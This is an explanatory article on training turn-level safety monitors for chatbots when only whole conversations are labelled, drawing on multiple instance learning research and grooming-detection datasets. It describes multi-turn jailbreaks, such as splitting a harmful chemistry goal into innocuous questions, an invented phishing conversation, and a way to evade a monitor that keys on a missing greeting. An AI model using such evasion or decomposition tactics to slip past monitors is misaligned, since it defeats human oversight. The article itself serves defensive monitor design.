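# Training turn-level safety monitors when only whole conversations are flagged

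## What a conversation-level flag does not say

A safety monitor for a chatbot is a program that reads conversations between people and a language model and picks out those in which the model helps someone do harm. Most such monitors are classifiers, trained on past conversations with a verdict on each to learn which features of the text go with which verdict. Often the verdict is a conversation-level label, a single mark of safe or unsafe for the whole transcript. In use, however, the program must work as a turn-level monitor, which sees one turn at a time (a message by the user or the assistant) and produces a score or a decision after each, before the conversation is over. A conversation-level label shows only whether the conversation is unsafe. It doesn't show which turn made it unsafe or when the system should act, though these questions are easy to confuse with the first.

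In an invented eight-message conversation, the user says in message 1 that they run security training at a hospital, and the assistant offers to help in message 2. In message 3 the user asks for an email in the style of the hospital's payroll office, telling staff to confirm their bank details on a linked page. The assistant writes it in message 4. In message 5 the user asks for a version short enough for a phone screen, which the assistant provides in message 6. In message 7 the user says that they have never worked at the hospital and want the staff's salaries to go into their own account, and asks when people read email least carefully. The assistant answers in message 8. A moderator reads the transcript and marks it unsafe, but this label does not identify which of the eight messages a monitor should learn from.

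### Three senses of "offending turn"

Most readers would point to message 7. It is the offending turn in the rule-breaking sense, meaning that someone who saw only that message would object to it. A monitor trained on such messages would rarely flag innocent users, but it would catch this conversation late, because the user has had a working fraudulent email since message 4.

The removal sense gives a different answer, because it counts a turn as offending if removing it would have made the outcome safe. Here the unsafe outcome is that the user leaves with the email. Suppose the assistant would have refused message 3 from a stranger and complied only because of the claim in message 1. Then message 1 is an offending turn, although there is nothing wrong with it. Message 3 is also one, because without it there would be no email. Message 7 is not, because the user keeps the email whether or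 not they confess. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) tests for this sense directly by replacing a turn with neutral text, rerunning the conversation with the other user turns unchanged, and measuring how far the unsafe score falls. The result depends on the assistant as much as on the words. If the model would have written the email for anyone, message 1 is no longer an offending turn.

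In the enabling sense, the offending turn is the first one that makes the harm possible. Here that is message 4, which contains the first usable email. TurnGate, a monitor trained on turns of this kind, uses a formal version of this definition. This sense is the most relevant to deciding when to act, because the fraud can still be prevented at message 4 but not at message 7. But a real security trainer would send messages 1 and 3 word for word and should get message 4 in reply. Training a monitor to object to message 4 may therefore cause over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests.

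Depending on the sense used, one transcript yields message 7, messages 1 and 3, or message 4, but the moderator's mark is the same in every case.

### How transcripts come to carry one label

A well-documented example is Anthropic's public set of 38,961 red-teaming transcripts. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 recruited crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it say harmful things. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end of each conversation, the worker rated their own success from 0 to 4.

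That rating covers the attempt as a whole, and workers were not asked which reply was bad. It concerns what the assistant said, so a vicious request that the assistant firmly refused gets a 0. A low rating therefore does not mean that every message was innocent. The ratings cluster at 0 and 4, and workers reported success in about 35% of attempts.

The team trained a scoring model on the workers' choices between pairs of candidate replies, then used it to rate the harmlessness of each assistant message given everything before it. They reduced each conversation's scores to the lowest one, as a bound on how badly the assistant had behaved. The released records include this minimum but don't identify the reply it came from. Anthropic did not release the scoring model either, so later users of the data cannot use it to find that reply. The team did not score the user's messages in this way.

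The pairwise choices were turn-level information, since workers picked the more harmful of two candidates after each turn. But these choices were only relative, so the candidate picked as more harmful could still be a polite refusal if both were.

The harmful reply may not be the last one, even though a successful attack would seem to end there. In both low-scoring conversations that Ganguli and colleagues print, the assistant helped at first and resisted later. Raters also disagree about the label itself. Three reviewers reread each of 1,000 sampled transcripts and rated the attacker's success again. Agreement between them and the original attacker, measured by Fleiss's kappa (1 would be perfect), was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers collapsed the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. Any method that tries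 to infer the harmful turn from the label is therefore using a label that raters often disagree on.

More recent collections are larger and work in much the same way. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, trained a detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks. They count a conversation as a jailbreak if any assistant turn contains harmful content that the user elicited by manipulation. This definition refers to single turns, but the detector was trained on one label per conversation. It has a component that could score turns separately, but they set that component's weight in training to zero. They also warn that some datasets label every attempt as a jailbreak, while others label only successful ones. If the two kinds were pooled, some flagged conversations would contain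 no harmful reply.

Turn-by-turn labels exist, but in smaller amounts. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) describes 2,177 dialogues, about a forty-fifth of the number just mentioned, in which human raters judged every prompt and response for attack intent and scored the severity of each malicious category from 0 to 10. The raters knew the attacker's objective from the outset, which makes their labels richer but harder for a monitor to match. For example, a rater who knows that the hospital user is a thief may well mark message 1, but a monitor reading that message as it arrives doesn't know the user's objective.

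### Bags, instances and pooling rules

In machine learning, the general problem is called multiple instance learning (MIL), where only groups of items have labels. The group is called a bag and each item an instance, so here the conversation is the bag and each turn is an instance. The original application, from 1997, was drug chemistry. A molecule can fold into many shapes, and chemists could observe whether the molecule smelled of musk but not which shape was responsible. *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*, by Foulds and Frank, repeats a more everyday example in which a jailer knows which keychains open a door and has to work out which keys do.

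Both examples rest on what the literature calls the standard assumption. Each instance has a hidden label of its own, and a bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive. An early statement is that of Maron and Lozano-Perez, in *A Framework for Multiple-Instance Learning*. With 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and with y₁ to yₙ as the hidden labels of the n turns, the label Y of the conversation is

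Y = max(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ).

Under this assumption, every turn in a safe conversation must have the label 0, but a flag means only that at least one turn in the conversation has the label 1. A learner can therefore be certain of a single turn's label only if the turn comes from a safe conversation.

Conversations fit this setup imperfectly because their turns are ordered and depend on one another. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) states the usual condition that the instances in a bag are unordered and independent of one another. Message 5 of the hospital conversation, a request for something shorter, makes no sense without message 3. The common fix is to score each turn together with its prefix, the conversation up to that point, so that each instance includes its context.

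To train on bag labels, a developer needs a pooling rule, a formula that combines the instance scores into one bag score. The developer can then compare the bag score with the label and use the error to correct the instance scores. In the table below, p₁ to pₙ are the monitor's scores for the turns, each between 0 and 1. The last column applies each rule to a four-turn conversation with scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1.

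| Pooling rule | Conversation score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | max(p₁, …, pₙ) | 0.9 |
| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.3 |
| Noisy-OR | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) | about 0.93 |
| Attention | a₁p₁ + … + aₙpₙ, with learned weights that sum to 1 | from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on the weights |

The noisy-OR treats each turn's score as an independent chance that the turn is unsafe and computes the chance that at least one turn is unsafe. Here that is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1 − 0.0729, or about 0.93.

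In attention pooling, a small neural network sets the weights. Ilse and colleagues represent each instance (here, a turn) as a list of numbers hₜ, compute eₜ = w · tanh(Vhₜ) with learned parameters w and V, and set aₜ = exp(eₜ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ)). In their version, the weights average the representations hₜ and a classifier takes that average as input, so no turn gets its own score. A high weight is only a proxy for a turn score, because the classifier may rely on a turn that isn't itself harmful.

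These rules differ most in which turns receive an error signal. Under the maximum, only the highest-scoring item receives one, as *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018) points out for sound recordings, so other occurrences of the same event can go unlearned. The mean pushes the scores of all turns in a flagged conversation upwards equally. It also dilutes high scores, so with a cut-off of 0.5, the four-turn conversation above passes as safe. Ilse and colleagues call the mean "definitely" a bad way to combine instance scores, though it has sometimes beaten the maximum at predicting the label of a whole recording.

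With noisy-OR, a monitor can satisfy an unsafe label without any turn standing out, since ten turns at 0.2 each give 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. Long conversations can also look dangerous merely because they are long, as twenty unremarkable turns at 0.1 each give 0.88. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, found that max pooling could identify when events occurred in speech and sound recordings, but noisy-OR could not.

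Under any of the rules, a monitor can classify a conversation correctly without finding the right turn. Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016) explain why in *Multiple Instance Learning*. Once a classifier has found one positive instance in a positive bag, its mistakes on the other instances don't affect whether it classifies the bag correctly. In a negative bag, a single false alarm is enough to misclassify the bag. If 1% of the instances in every negative bag set off a false alarm, accuracy is 99% on those instances and 0% on those bags. Conversation-level accuracy can therefore badly overstate or understate turn-level accuracy.

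### Copying the label to every turn

The simplest approach, label copying, uses no pooling rule. It gives every turn or prefix the label of its conversation and trains on those labels as if they were real. The MIL literature calls this single instance learning. *Multiple Instance Learning for ECG Risk Stratification* (2018) applies it to heart recordings, giving each instance the label of its collection. The goal there was to predict the patient's outcome, so an error on one instance matters little. Such errors matter more for a turn-level monitor, because its output is a prediction for each turn.

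If a flagged conversation has ten turns and only one is offending, copying the conversation's label to every turn produces ten positive labels, nine of them wrong. Under the standard assumption that a safe conversation contains no offending turns, the labels copied from safe conversations are all correct. All the wrong labels are therefore positive, and they train the monitor to flag harmless turns.

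A monitor can still learn to pick out offending turns when nine tenths of the labels copied from flagged conversations are wrong. A classifier trained on copied labels tends to score each kind of turn by the share of its appearances that fall in flagged conversations. "Thanks, can you shorten that?" appears about equally often in flagged and unflagged conversations, so if half the data are flagged, its score settles near 0.5. The score of a message that occurs only in flagged conversations moves towards 1. Offending turns therefore score higher than harmless ones if the harmless ones are spread evenly. The method breaks down when some harmless kind of turn appears disproportionately in flagged conversations, because it then gets a high score too.

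*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact account of this failure in programs that learn to locate an object in a picture from labels that indicate only whether the object is present. For example, many photographs of ducks contain water, but few show the ducks' feet. If water predicts the label "duck" more strongly than feet do, no threshold on the strength of the prediction can keep the feet and discard the water, even if the program knows the true probabilities exactly.

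The same thing can happen with the hospital user's messages. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has 1,000 flagged and 1,000 safe conversations. The claim to run security training appears in 300 flagged and 20 safe ones, because attackers use it for all sorts of purposes. The request for a payroll email appears in 100 flagged and 25 safe ones. The claim then scores 300/320, or about 0.94, and the request 100/125, or 0.8. If the developer wants the monitor to act on the request, any threshold low enough to catch it also catches everyone who makes the claim. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) gives the comparison as a ratio, which for this case reads

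p(flag | request) / p(flag | claim) = [p(request | flag) / p(claim | flag)] × [p(claim) / p(request)].

With the figures above, the formula gives (0.1 / 0.3) × (320 / 125), or about 0.85, and any value under 1 indicates a problem. The formula also shows how to fix it. If the developer adds 200 safe conversations in which people make the claim and then ask for a slide deck or a quiz, the claim's score falls to 300/520, about 0.58, and a threshold of 0.7 then separates the two. These are hard negatives, harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in topic or wording. Hu and colleagues included some in their training data, in the form of benign conversations with the length, polite follow-ups or rising complexity of an attack.

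### Why more data may not help

No pooling rule helps when the claim and the request always occur together in flagged conversations and never occur in safe ones. One monitor could give the claim a score of 1 and everything else 0, while another could give the request 1 and everything else 0. Under the maximum or the noisy-OR, both monitors assign 1 to every flagged conversation and 0 to every safe one. Under the mean, they give identical fractions, and attention can put its weight on either message. Both monitors therefore fit the labels equally well, and more conversations with the same pattern would not distinguish them.

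Which message the monitor learns to flag may be accidental. Maximum pooling corrects only the highest-scoring turn, so if one message scores slightly higher early in training, its lead is likely to grow. A developer who retrains from a different random start might get a monitor that flags the other message, with the same conversation-level accuracy but different false alarms.

Telling the request and the claim apart requires a conversation that contains one without the other. A flagged conversation with the request but not the claim is not enough. It shows that the claim is not needed for a flag, but the claim might still be harmful on its own, since only safe conversations can show that a turn is safe. A safe conversation with the claim but not the request does show that the claim is safe, because under the standard assumption every turn in a safe conversation is safe.

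The other option is to collect some turn labels. Choe and colleagues argue that some direct evidence of this kind is unavoidable in their field, and that earlier researchers had used it without saying so, for instance when they chose a threshold by inspecting a few pictures. A developer who tunes a monitor by reading a handful of flagged transcripts and checking whether it flags the right turns is doing the same. Formal results on when single instances can be learned from bags also require conditions that rule out coincidences of this kind.

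### Harm without a harmful turn

Unlike the cases so far, some conversations have no turn that is offending in any sense a monitor could apply to the turn itself. Hu and colleagues include 2,095 jailbreaks in which the user splits a harmful goal into innocuous questions, such as separate ones about chemical ingredients, synthesis conditions and purification. Their largest category, with 24,392 of the 48,339 jailbreaks, consists of requests framed as respectable, and they note that each turn may look benign in isolation.

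The standard assumption fails on such cases if the monitor judges each turn alone. Suppose each of the three chemistry questions appears by itself in students' safe conversations. Under the assumption, all three questions are safe, yet a flagged conversation consisting only of those questions must contain an unsafe turn. A monitor with maximum pooling cannot fit both facts. It will either miss the attack or raise the score of one of the questions. Raising the score of the question students ask least often causes the fewest false alarms, but the students who do ask it will still trigger them.

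Foulds and Frank illustrate the same difficulty with photographs of beaches. An ocean scene contains water, a desert contains sand, and a beach contains both, so no single patch identifies a photograph as a beach. The label requires one patch of sand and another of water, whereas under the standard assumption one positive patch is enough. Carbonneau and colleagues add the example of a traffic jam, which takes many cars, and group all such cases under the collective assumption, where more than one instance defines the label. *A Two-Level Learning Method for Generalized Multi-instance Problems* (2003) sorts them by strictness. A bag may need at least one instance of each of several kinds, a minimum number of each, or a number of each between two limits. Rules like these can label the conversation correctly, but they no longer assume that a single turn determines the label.

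Part of the idea still works if we score prefixes instead of isolated turns. The prefix that ends with the answer to the third chemistry question is unsafe and the shorter ones are not, so "at least one unsafe instance" is true again. That answer is the offending turn in the enabling sense, but only because it came last. If the questions had been asked in another order, the offending turn would have been a different answer. In the removal sense all three questions may qualify, since the recipe is incomplete if any one is missing. In the rule-breaking sense none of them does. Label copying works badly here because it marks the first prefix as unsafe, though that prefix contains only a question about ingredients.

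The removal test can also find no effect. If the user asked for the same thing twice in different words, replacing either request alone changes nothing. Subramanian and colleagues found no supported effect from any local replacement in some unsafe conversations. They use these conversations to train the conversation-level verdict, but give no positive labels to the unverified text in them.

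## Multiple instance learning tested where the item labels are known

A developer who has only conversation-level labels cannot check whether a monitor flags the right turns. Some researchers avoid this problem by using data in which every instance has its own label. They train the model on only the bag labels, then compare its instance scores with the withheld instance labels.

### Finding offensive tweets from group labels

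Online platforms keep records of user reports and bans, which could serve as free training labels, but a report often covers a whole article, account or conversation and doesn't identify the offensive sentence. In *Multiple Instance Learning for Offensive Language Detection*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model could learn to find offensive sentences from such group-level labels. They built their training data from individually labelled tweets rather than real reports, putting the tweets into groups and marking a group as offensive if at least one tweet in it was. The data therefore satisfies the standard assumption of multiple instance learning by construction, whereas real users report some harmless posts and overlook some offensive ones.

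Their OLID-bags dataset consists of tweets that people had labelled. The researchers clustered the tweets by vocabulary and drew bags of two to eight from each cluster, which gave 4,152 training bags. In their other dataset, MINOR, each bag is a tweet with several of its replies, which is closer to a conversation. Three annotators labelled each of its 1,501 test tweets, but the labels for its 13,855 training bags came from a classifier trained on the original OLID tweets. That classifier gets about 19% of the test tweets wrong.

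Liu and colleagues compared nine ways of computing a bag score from tweets, all built on the language model BERT. Their own method, mutual attention, did best. It computes a raw score for each tweet and uses it both to decide whether the tweet is offensive and to set its attention weight, so a tweet that looks more offensive always weighs more. The model then scores the bag from the weighted average of the tweets' representations and blends this score into each tweet's score, which pulls tweets in harmless-looking bags towards "not offensive". The final prediction is 0.8 times the bag score plus 0.2 times the weighted average of the tweet scores, and training compares only this prediction with a label.

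The main measure is macro-F1. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are offensive with the share of offensive tweets that the model flags, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for offensive tweets with the F1 for harmless ones. On single tweets from OLID-bags, mutual attention scored 0.792 and a BERT model trained on every tweet's label scored 0.801, a gap no larger than the usual variation between training runs. On MINOR, the scores were 0.832 and 0.845. The pooling rule mattered more than the missing labels did. On OLID-bags, taking the plain mean of the tweet scores gave only 0.643, while taking the maximum gave 0.775.

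The result also held on new data. On single tweets from MINOR, a model trained on OLID-bags scored 0.797, and the classifier trained on individual OLID labels scored 0.799.

These figures are encouraging, but the task is easier than finding the offending turn in a long conversation. About 41% of the tweets in OLID-bags' offensive bags are offensive, and 54% in MINOR's, so giving each tweet its bag's label would often be right. An insult is also usually recognizable by itself, which makes it offending in the rule-breaking sense, unlike the payroll email in the hospital conversation. Finally, each model's decision threshold was chosen by searching for the best macro-F1 on development data that also had tweet labels, so a developer with only reports would have to set it another way.

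The problem is harder on live-streaming platforms such as Douyin, a Chinese video platform, where the available label may cover a whole room while the harm comes from a few accounts coordinating among many ordinary viewers. One MIL detector for such rooms treats the room as the bag and a user's actions within a time window as the instance. It predicts the room's label better than earlier methods and highlights suspicious segments for moderators, but its accuracy on rooms doesn't establish that it highlights the right segments.

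### Why bag accuracy is a poor guide

*Instance-level accuracy versus bag-level accuracy in multi-instance learning* (2016) shows by analysis and experiment that the best model for classifying bags is not necessarily the best for classifying instances. A developer therefore can't rely on conversation-level labels alone to choose between turn-level monitors. Vanwinckelen (2017) describes the research in detail in *Towards Declarative Statistical Inference*.

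The analysis assumes that instances in a bag are independent of one another. Let TP be the share of positive instances that a classifier flags, and TN the share of negative instances that it leaves alone. A bag of n negative instances comes out right only if the classifier leaves all of them alone, which has probability

TNⁿ.

A bag with n negative and p positive instances comes out right unless the classifier leaves every instance alone, so the probability is

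1 − TNⁿ(1 − TP)ᵖ.

The second formula counts a bag as correct even if the classifier misses the positive instance and wrongly flags a harmless one in the same bag.

Vanwinckelen compares two classifiers on data in which one in seven instances and half of the bags are positive. In arrangement A, each negative bag has five instances, and each positive bag has one positive and one negative instance. In arrangement B, each negative bag has one instance, and each positive bag has one positive and five negative instances.

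| Classifier | Instances right | Bags right, A | Bags right, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags most things (TP 0.9, TN 0.2) | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Flags fewer (TP 0.2, TN 0.7) | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

Both classifiers behave the same way and have the same instance accuracy in the two arrangements, but regrouping the instances reverses which one scores better on bags. In arrangement B, the second classifier flags 87% of positive bags although it recognizes only 20% of positive instances, because most of its successes come from false alarms on the five negative instances. A monitor can likewise be right about a long flagged conversation because of a false alarm, since each harmless turn is another chance for one.

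The experiments compared 14 learning algorithms on images, newsgroup posts and other data with known instance labels. The newsgroup data most resemble long conversations with one bad message. A bag holds about 40 short posts on average, and in positive bags only 3.6% of the posts come from the target newsgroup. When the target was alt.atheism, the probability that the better of two algorithms on bags was also better on instances had a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 73%, compared with 50% by chance.

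Accuracy can mislead at the instance level too. On the same data, an algorithm called Diverse Density classified 98.3% of posts correctly, about what it would have achieved by flagging nothing. A better measure here is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive instance scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Diverse Density's AUC was 0.384, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

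On some of the image data, algorithms that ranked high on bags tended to rank low on instances. The task was to recognize photographs containing a can of WD-40 (the bags) and the parts of each photograph that showed it (the instances). The algorithm with the best instance AUC, 0.825, had the worst bag AUC, 0.255. The algorithm with the second-best bag AUC, 0.890, had the worst instance AUC, 0.464. An algorithm that beat another on bags also beat it on instances with a probability between 19% and 37%, so a developer who chose between two of them by bag AUC would usually have picked the worse one for instances.

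### Models that learn from what is missing

A model may also label a bag correctly without relying on any positive instance. Under the standard assumption, only the presence of an unsafe instance can make a bag unsafe. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023) uses artificial datasets to test whether well-known models respect this assumption.

Their basic test uses lists of random numbers as instances. Positive bags contain one to four instances of a distinctive kind, along with ordinary background instances. During training, every negative bag also contains a bait instance that is very easy to recognize, and no positive bag does. A model can therefore fit the training data either by detecting the positive instances or by classifying a bag as positive whenever the bait is absent. At test time, Raff and Holt move the bait into the positive bags. This doesn't affect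 a model that detects positive instances, but a model that relies on the missing bait now labels positive bags negative and negative bags positive.

Each neural network was trained on 100,000 bags and tested on 10,000. The attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues had a training AUC of 1.000 and a test AUC of 0.000, so every positive test bag scored below every negative one. Three other popular designs had the same training and test AUCs. Two networks passed with a test AUC of 1.000: mi-Net, which scores instances separately and takes the maximum, and CausalMIL, which also infers a label for each instance.

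This could also happen with chat data. For example, a developer might take safe conversations from a company help desk, where the assistant always opens with the same greeting, and unsafe ones from red-teaming sessions, where it never does. The absence of the greeting then predicts the unsafe label perfectly. A monitor that learns this rule can't identify an offending turn, because it relies on a turn being missing. An attacker could also evade the monitor by having the assistant produce the greeting. Raff and Holt mention a similar attack on antivirus software, in which attackers add harmless content to a malicious file.

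Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Label copying also passed, with a test AUC of 0.998, although it ignores the standard assumption by design. The tests also score whole bags, so a model could pass and still be poor at telling instances apart.

Another test also showed that taking the maximum works poorly when no single turn is harmful on its own. In this test, a bag is positive only if it contains two different kinds of instance. The test AUC fell to 0.000 for mi-Net, while attention pooling scored 1.000 and was unaffected by the bait.

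### A condition for learning single instances

In *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?* (2024), Jang and Kwon tried to prove which pooling designs can learn about instances. They use the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which an algorithm is learnable if, given enough data, it very probably ends up with an error close to the lowest that any rule available to it could achieve. They assume that the algorithm can learn to classify bags and ask what more it needs to classify instances.

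The argument concerns what information a model uses to judge an instance. For turn 3 of a conversation, let H₃ be the set of all rules that judge the turn from its own content. Let A₃ be the set of extra rules that the model can form for turn 3 from material outside it, such as the other turns or the turn's position. Jang and Kwon's condition is that A₃ must lie inside H₃, and likewise for every other turn. In other words, outside material must not let the model judge a turn in a way that it couldn't have done from the turn's content alone. If the condition fails, the model can use the extra rules to lower its error on bags without getting better at telling which instance is positive.

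Attention pooling as used by Ilse and colleagues fails the condition. The classifier receives the weighted sum a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ, where hₜ represents turn t and aₜ is its weight. Turn 3 contributes a₃h₃, but the weights must sum to 1, so a₃ depends on every turn. If the user rewrites turn 1, the contribution of turn 3 changes even though turn 3 is the same, and no function of turn 3 alone can reproduce that change. A₃ is therefore not contained in H₃, and by the paper's Theorem 8 the design is not learnable for instances.

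Conjunctive pooling satisfies the condition with a small change to the formula. It first gives each turn a score pₜ from that turn's content alone, then computes a₁p₁ + … + aₙpₙ. The other turns still affect turn 3's weight, a₃, but no longer affect its score, p₃. By Theorem 9, this design is learnable for instances even when the instances in a bag depend on one another. Theorem 6 gives the same guarantee for the maximum and the mean only if the instances are independent.

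Jang and Kwon tested the theory on bags of ten handwritten digits with four possible labels. For example, a bag gets label 1 if it contains both a 3 and a 5, and label 2 if it contains a 1 but no 7. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Model | Bag macro-F1 | Instance macro-F1 | Instance AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Loss-based attention | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
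| TransMIL | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Additive pooling | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Conjunctive pooling | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.95 |

TransMIL, in which instances exchange information before pooling, was the best model on bags and the worst on instances. Conjunctive pooling did slightly worse than TransMIL on bags but far better on instances. In a related experiment on such digits, the networks that had passed Raff and Holt's basic test did poorly even on bags, with mi-Net scoring 0.33 and CausalMIL 0.23. As in the two-kinds test, scoring instances separately didn't work well when the label depended on a combination.

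The condition is awkward for a turn-level monitor because it limits how the monitor can use context. Theorem 10 rules out recurrent networks, which carry information from earlier instances into the representation of later ones, and Theorem 11 rules out most uses of an instance's position in scoring it. In an experiment on web traffic data, Jang and Kwon measured how well models ranked the truly anomalous moments first, with 1 as a perfect score. A model without position information scored 0.676. Using position only to set the attention weights raised the score to 0.727, while using it to score the moments lowered it to 0.642.

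The usual way to give a monitor context is to score each turn together with its prefix. This satisfies the condition if the whole prefix counts as the instance, but the score then applies to the whole prefix, so a high score after message 4 doesn't show whether message 1, 3 or 4 caused it.

Jang and Kwon's theory is also inconsistent about instance labels. Their definition of the learning problem pairs each training instance with the label of its bag and measures instance error against that label, so a harmless turn in a flagged conversation counts as unsafe. The proof of Theorem 6, however, uses the instances' own labels. Showing that a problem is "learnable for instances" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a monitor can learn to find the offending turn.

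### Every conversation right, every offending turn wrong

In an invented example, a developer has 100 flagged and 100 safe conversations, with four user turns in each. Every flagged conversation contains an offending request, followed by the message "Please keep this between us". The safe conversations contain only ordinary questions. The developer trains a monitor with attention pooling that represents each turn by one number. It classifies a conversation as unsafe if the weighted average of these numbers exceeds 1. The table shows what the monitor might learn from a flagged conversation.

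| Turn | Representation | Weight | Verdict on the turn alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary question | 0 | 0.2 | safe |
| 2. Offending request | −1 | 0.2 | safe |
| 3. "Please keep this between us" | 5 | 0.4 | unsafe |
| 4. Ordinary question | 0 | 0.2 | safe |

The flagged conversation scores 0.2 × (−1) + 0.4 × 5 = 1.8, which is unsafe, and a safe conversation scores 0. The monitor therefore classifies all 200 conversations correctly, but it misses all 100 offending requests and flags 100 harmless messages. Its accuracy on turns is 75%, lower than the 87.5% it would get by flagging nothing. The offending request counts as evidence of safety, so replacing it with an ordinary question raises the score from 1.8 to 2.

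A model with conjunctive pooling can make the same mistake on these data by giving turn 3 a score of 1 and every other turn a score of 0. With the same weights, each flagged conversation scores 0.4 and each safe one scores 0, so a cut-off of 0.2 separates them perfectly. Theorem 9 cannot rule this out, because the labels fit both turns equally well. Adding a few safe conversations in which someone plans a surprise party and asks the assistant to keep it quiet would help more here than changing the pooling rule.

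### Attention weights as a ranking

More recent work addresses the concern about pooling representations. *LadderMIL* (2025) uses Jang and Kwon's condition to argue that its own method can learn to classify individual instances, but does not independently test the theory. Du, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Multiple-Instance Learning from Feature Space to Probability Space*, found that deep MIL models that work with representations risk degrading as data become more complex, and they propose working with probabilities instead.

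Developers who use attention pooling may need the weights only to rank turns, not to classify them. Jang and Kwon note that instances that matter more to the bag's label tend to get higher weights, and that earlier researchers had found such weights helpful for predicting instances. Their results also show that a model can be much better at ranking instances than at classifying them. Attention pooling had an instance macro-F1 of only 0.32 but an AUC of 0.73, which is well above chance.

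Even a model trained by copying each bag's label to its instances can rank instances fairly well. In Vanwinckelen's experiment with the WD-40 can, a decision tree trained this way had an instance AUC of 0.744, beating six of the seven algorithms designed around the standard assumption. Those algorithms are often good at finding the most obvious positive instance in a bag but poor at finding the rest, because finding one is enough to classify the bag correctly.

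A ranking of turns helps a moderator decide which message in a flagged transcript to read first, but it is less useful to a monitor that must decide whether to act. Attention weights sum to 1 in every conversation, so some turn ranks highest even when all of them are harmless, and a developer who treats the top turn as offending will produce false attributions. The weights also depend on conversation length. With equal weights, each turn gets 0.25 in a conversation of four turns and 0.05 in one of twenty, so a fixed threshold does not have the same meaning in both. The problem is worse in live use, because the first message is the only one so far and always has a weight of 1.

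The raw scores behind the weights don't have this problem if the model computes each one only from its own turn. Liu and colleagues used such scores to classify single tweets with an attention-pooling model. On OLID-bags they reached a macro-F1 of 0.772, almost the same as the 0.775 for maximum pooling and far from the collapse Jang and Kwon saw with digits. The most likely reason is the task, since one insult is enough to make a group of tweets offensive, while a digit's effect on the label often depends on the other digits present.

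## Grooming chats: detectors trained on chat-level labels

In online grooming, an adult gains a child's trust over the internet in order to abuse them. Researchers trying to detect it had to work with coarse labels long before anyone monitored chatbots. Their public datasets label a whole chat, or one of the people in it, as predatory, but a warning protects the child only if it comes during the chat.

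### A competition with two tasks

PAN, a series of competitions in forensic text analysis, set two tasks in 2012. Participants had to find the predators among the users in a large collection of chats, and then find the lines that were "most distinctive of the predator bad behavior". The training data named 142 of 97,671 users as predators but did not mark any lines. According to *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms* (Peersman, Vaassen and colleagues, 2012), participants had no guidelines on which lines would count, and the organizers decided which submitted lines were correct.

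PAN's results page, *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012), lists a best score of 0.93 for finding predators and 0.48 for finding telling lines. These scores are not directly comparable because the predator score, F0.5, gives more weight to precision (the share of flagged users who are predators), while the line score, F3, gives more weight to recall (the share of telling lines that a system finds). Still, the team that won the predator task scored 0.0002 on lines, so doing well at one task did not mean doing well at the other.

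The winners of the line task flagged users and returned every line those users had written, as Preuß, Bayha and colleagues (2021) explain in *Automatically Identifying Online Grooming Chats Using CNN-based Feature Extraction*. This is label copying, because each message gets the label of the person who wrote it. Only 9% of the returned lines were correct, but they included 89% of all the correct ones, and F3 weights recall more heavily than precision. Peersman and colleagues instead selected lines with a dictionary of expressions tied to stages of grooming. Their precision was 36%, but they found only 26% of the correct lines and had an F3 score of 0.27.

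Peersman and colleagues also used copied labels, training a classifier to separate predators' posts from everyone else's as a step towards finding predators. On held-out data, it recognized 11,153 of 15,702 predator posts but also flagged 53,563 posts by other users. When the team averaged the scores of each user's ten most suspicious posts, they found 56 of 60 predators, with 93 false alarms among more than 32,000 users. The scores were therefore useful for finding predators, even though most of the flagged posts came from other users.

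Preuß and colleagues later tested whether line labels help. Two people labelled each message in the training data, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.79). A network trained only to distinguish predators from their chat partners found telling lines with a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 0.72. A similar network trained on the line labels found almost as many, with a recall of 0.70, and raised far fewer false flags, with a precision of 0.46. However, the annotators judged each message without seeing the earlier ones, and the researchers note that a word can be relevant in one context and harmless in another.

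### From finished chats to early warnings

Both PAN tasks concern finished chats, which suits a police investigation but not prevention. *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) defined a task in which a system reads a chat from the beginning and decides after every message whether to raise an alarm. An alarm is final, but the system never declares a chat safe while more messages may come, because a chat that starts harmlessly can still turn into grooming.

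Vogt and colleagues combined 497 complete grooming chats with 29,331 short segments of ordinary ones. The grooming chats come from Perverted Justice, an organization whose adult volunteers posed as children to help convict predators. The ordinary segments come from public chat rooms and from Omegle, a site that paired strangers. They include sexual conversations between consenting adults, which serve as hard negatives. For training, Vogt and colleagues also cut the grooming chats into segments of at most 150 messages and gave each segment the label of its chat.

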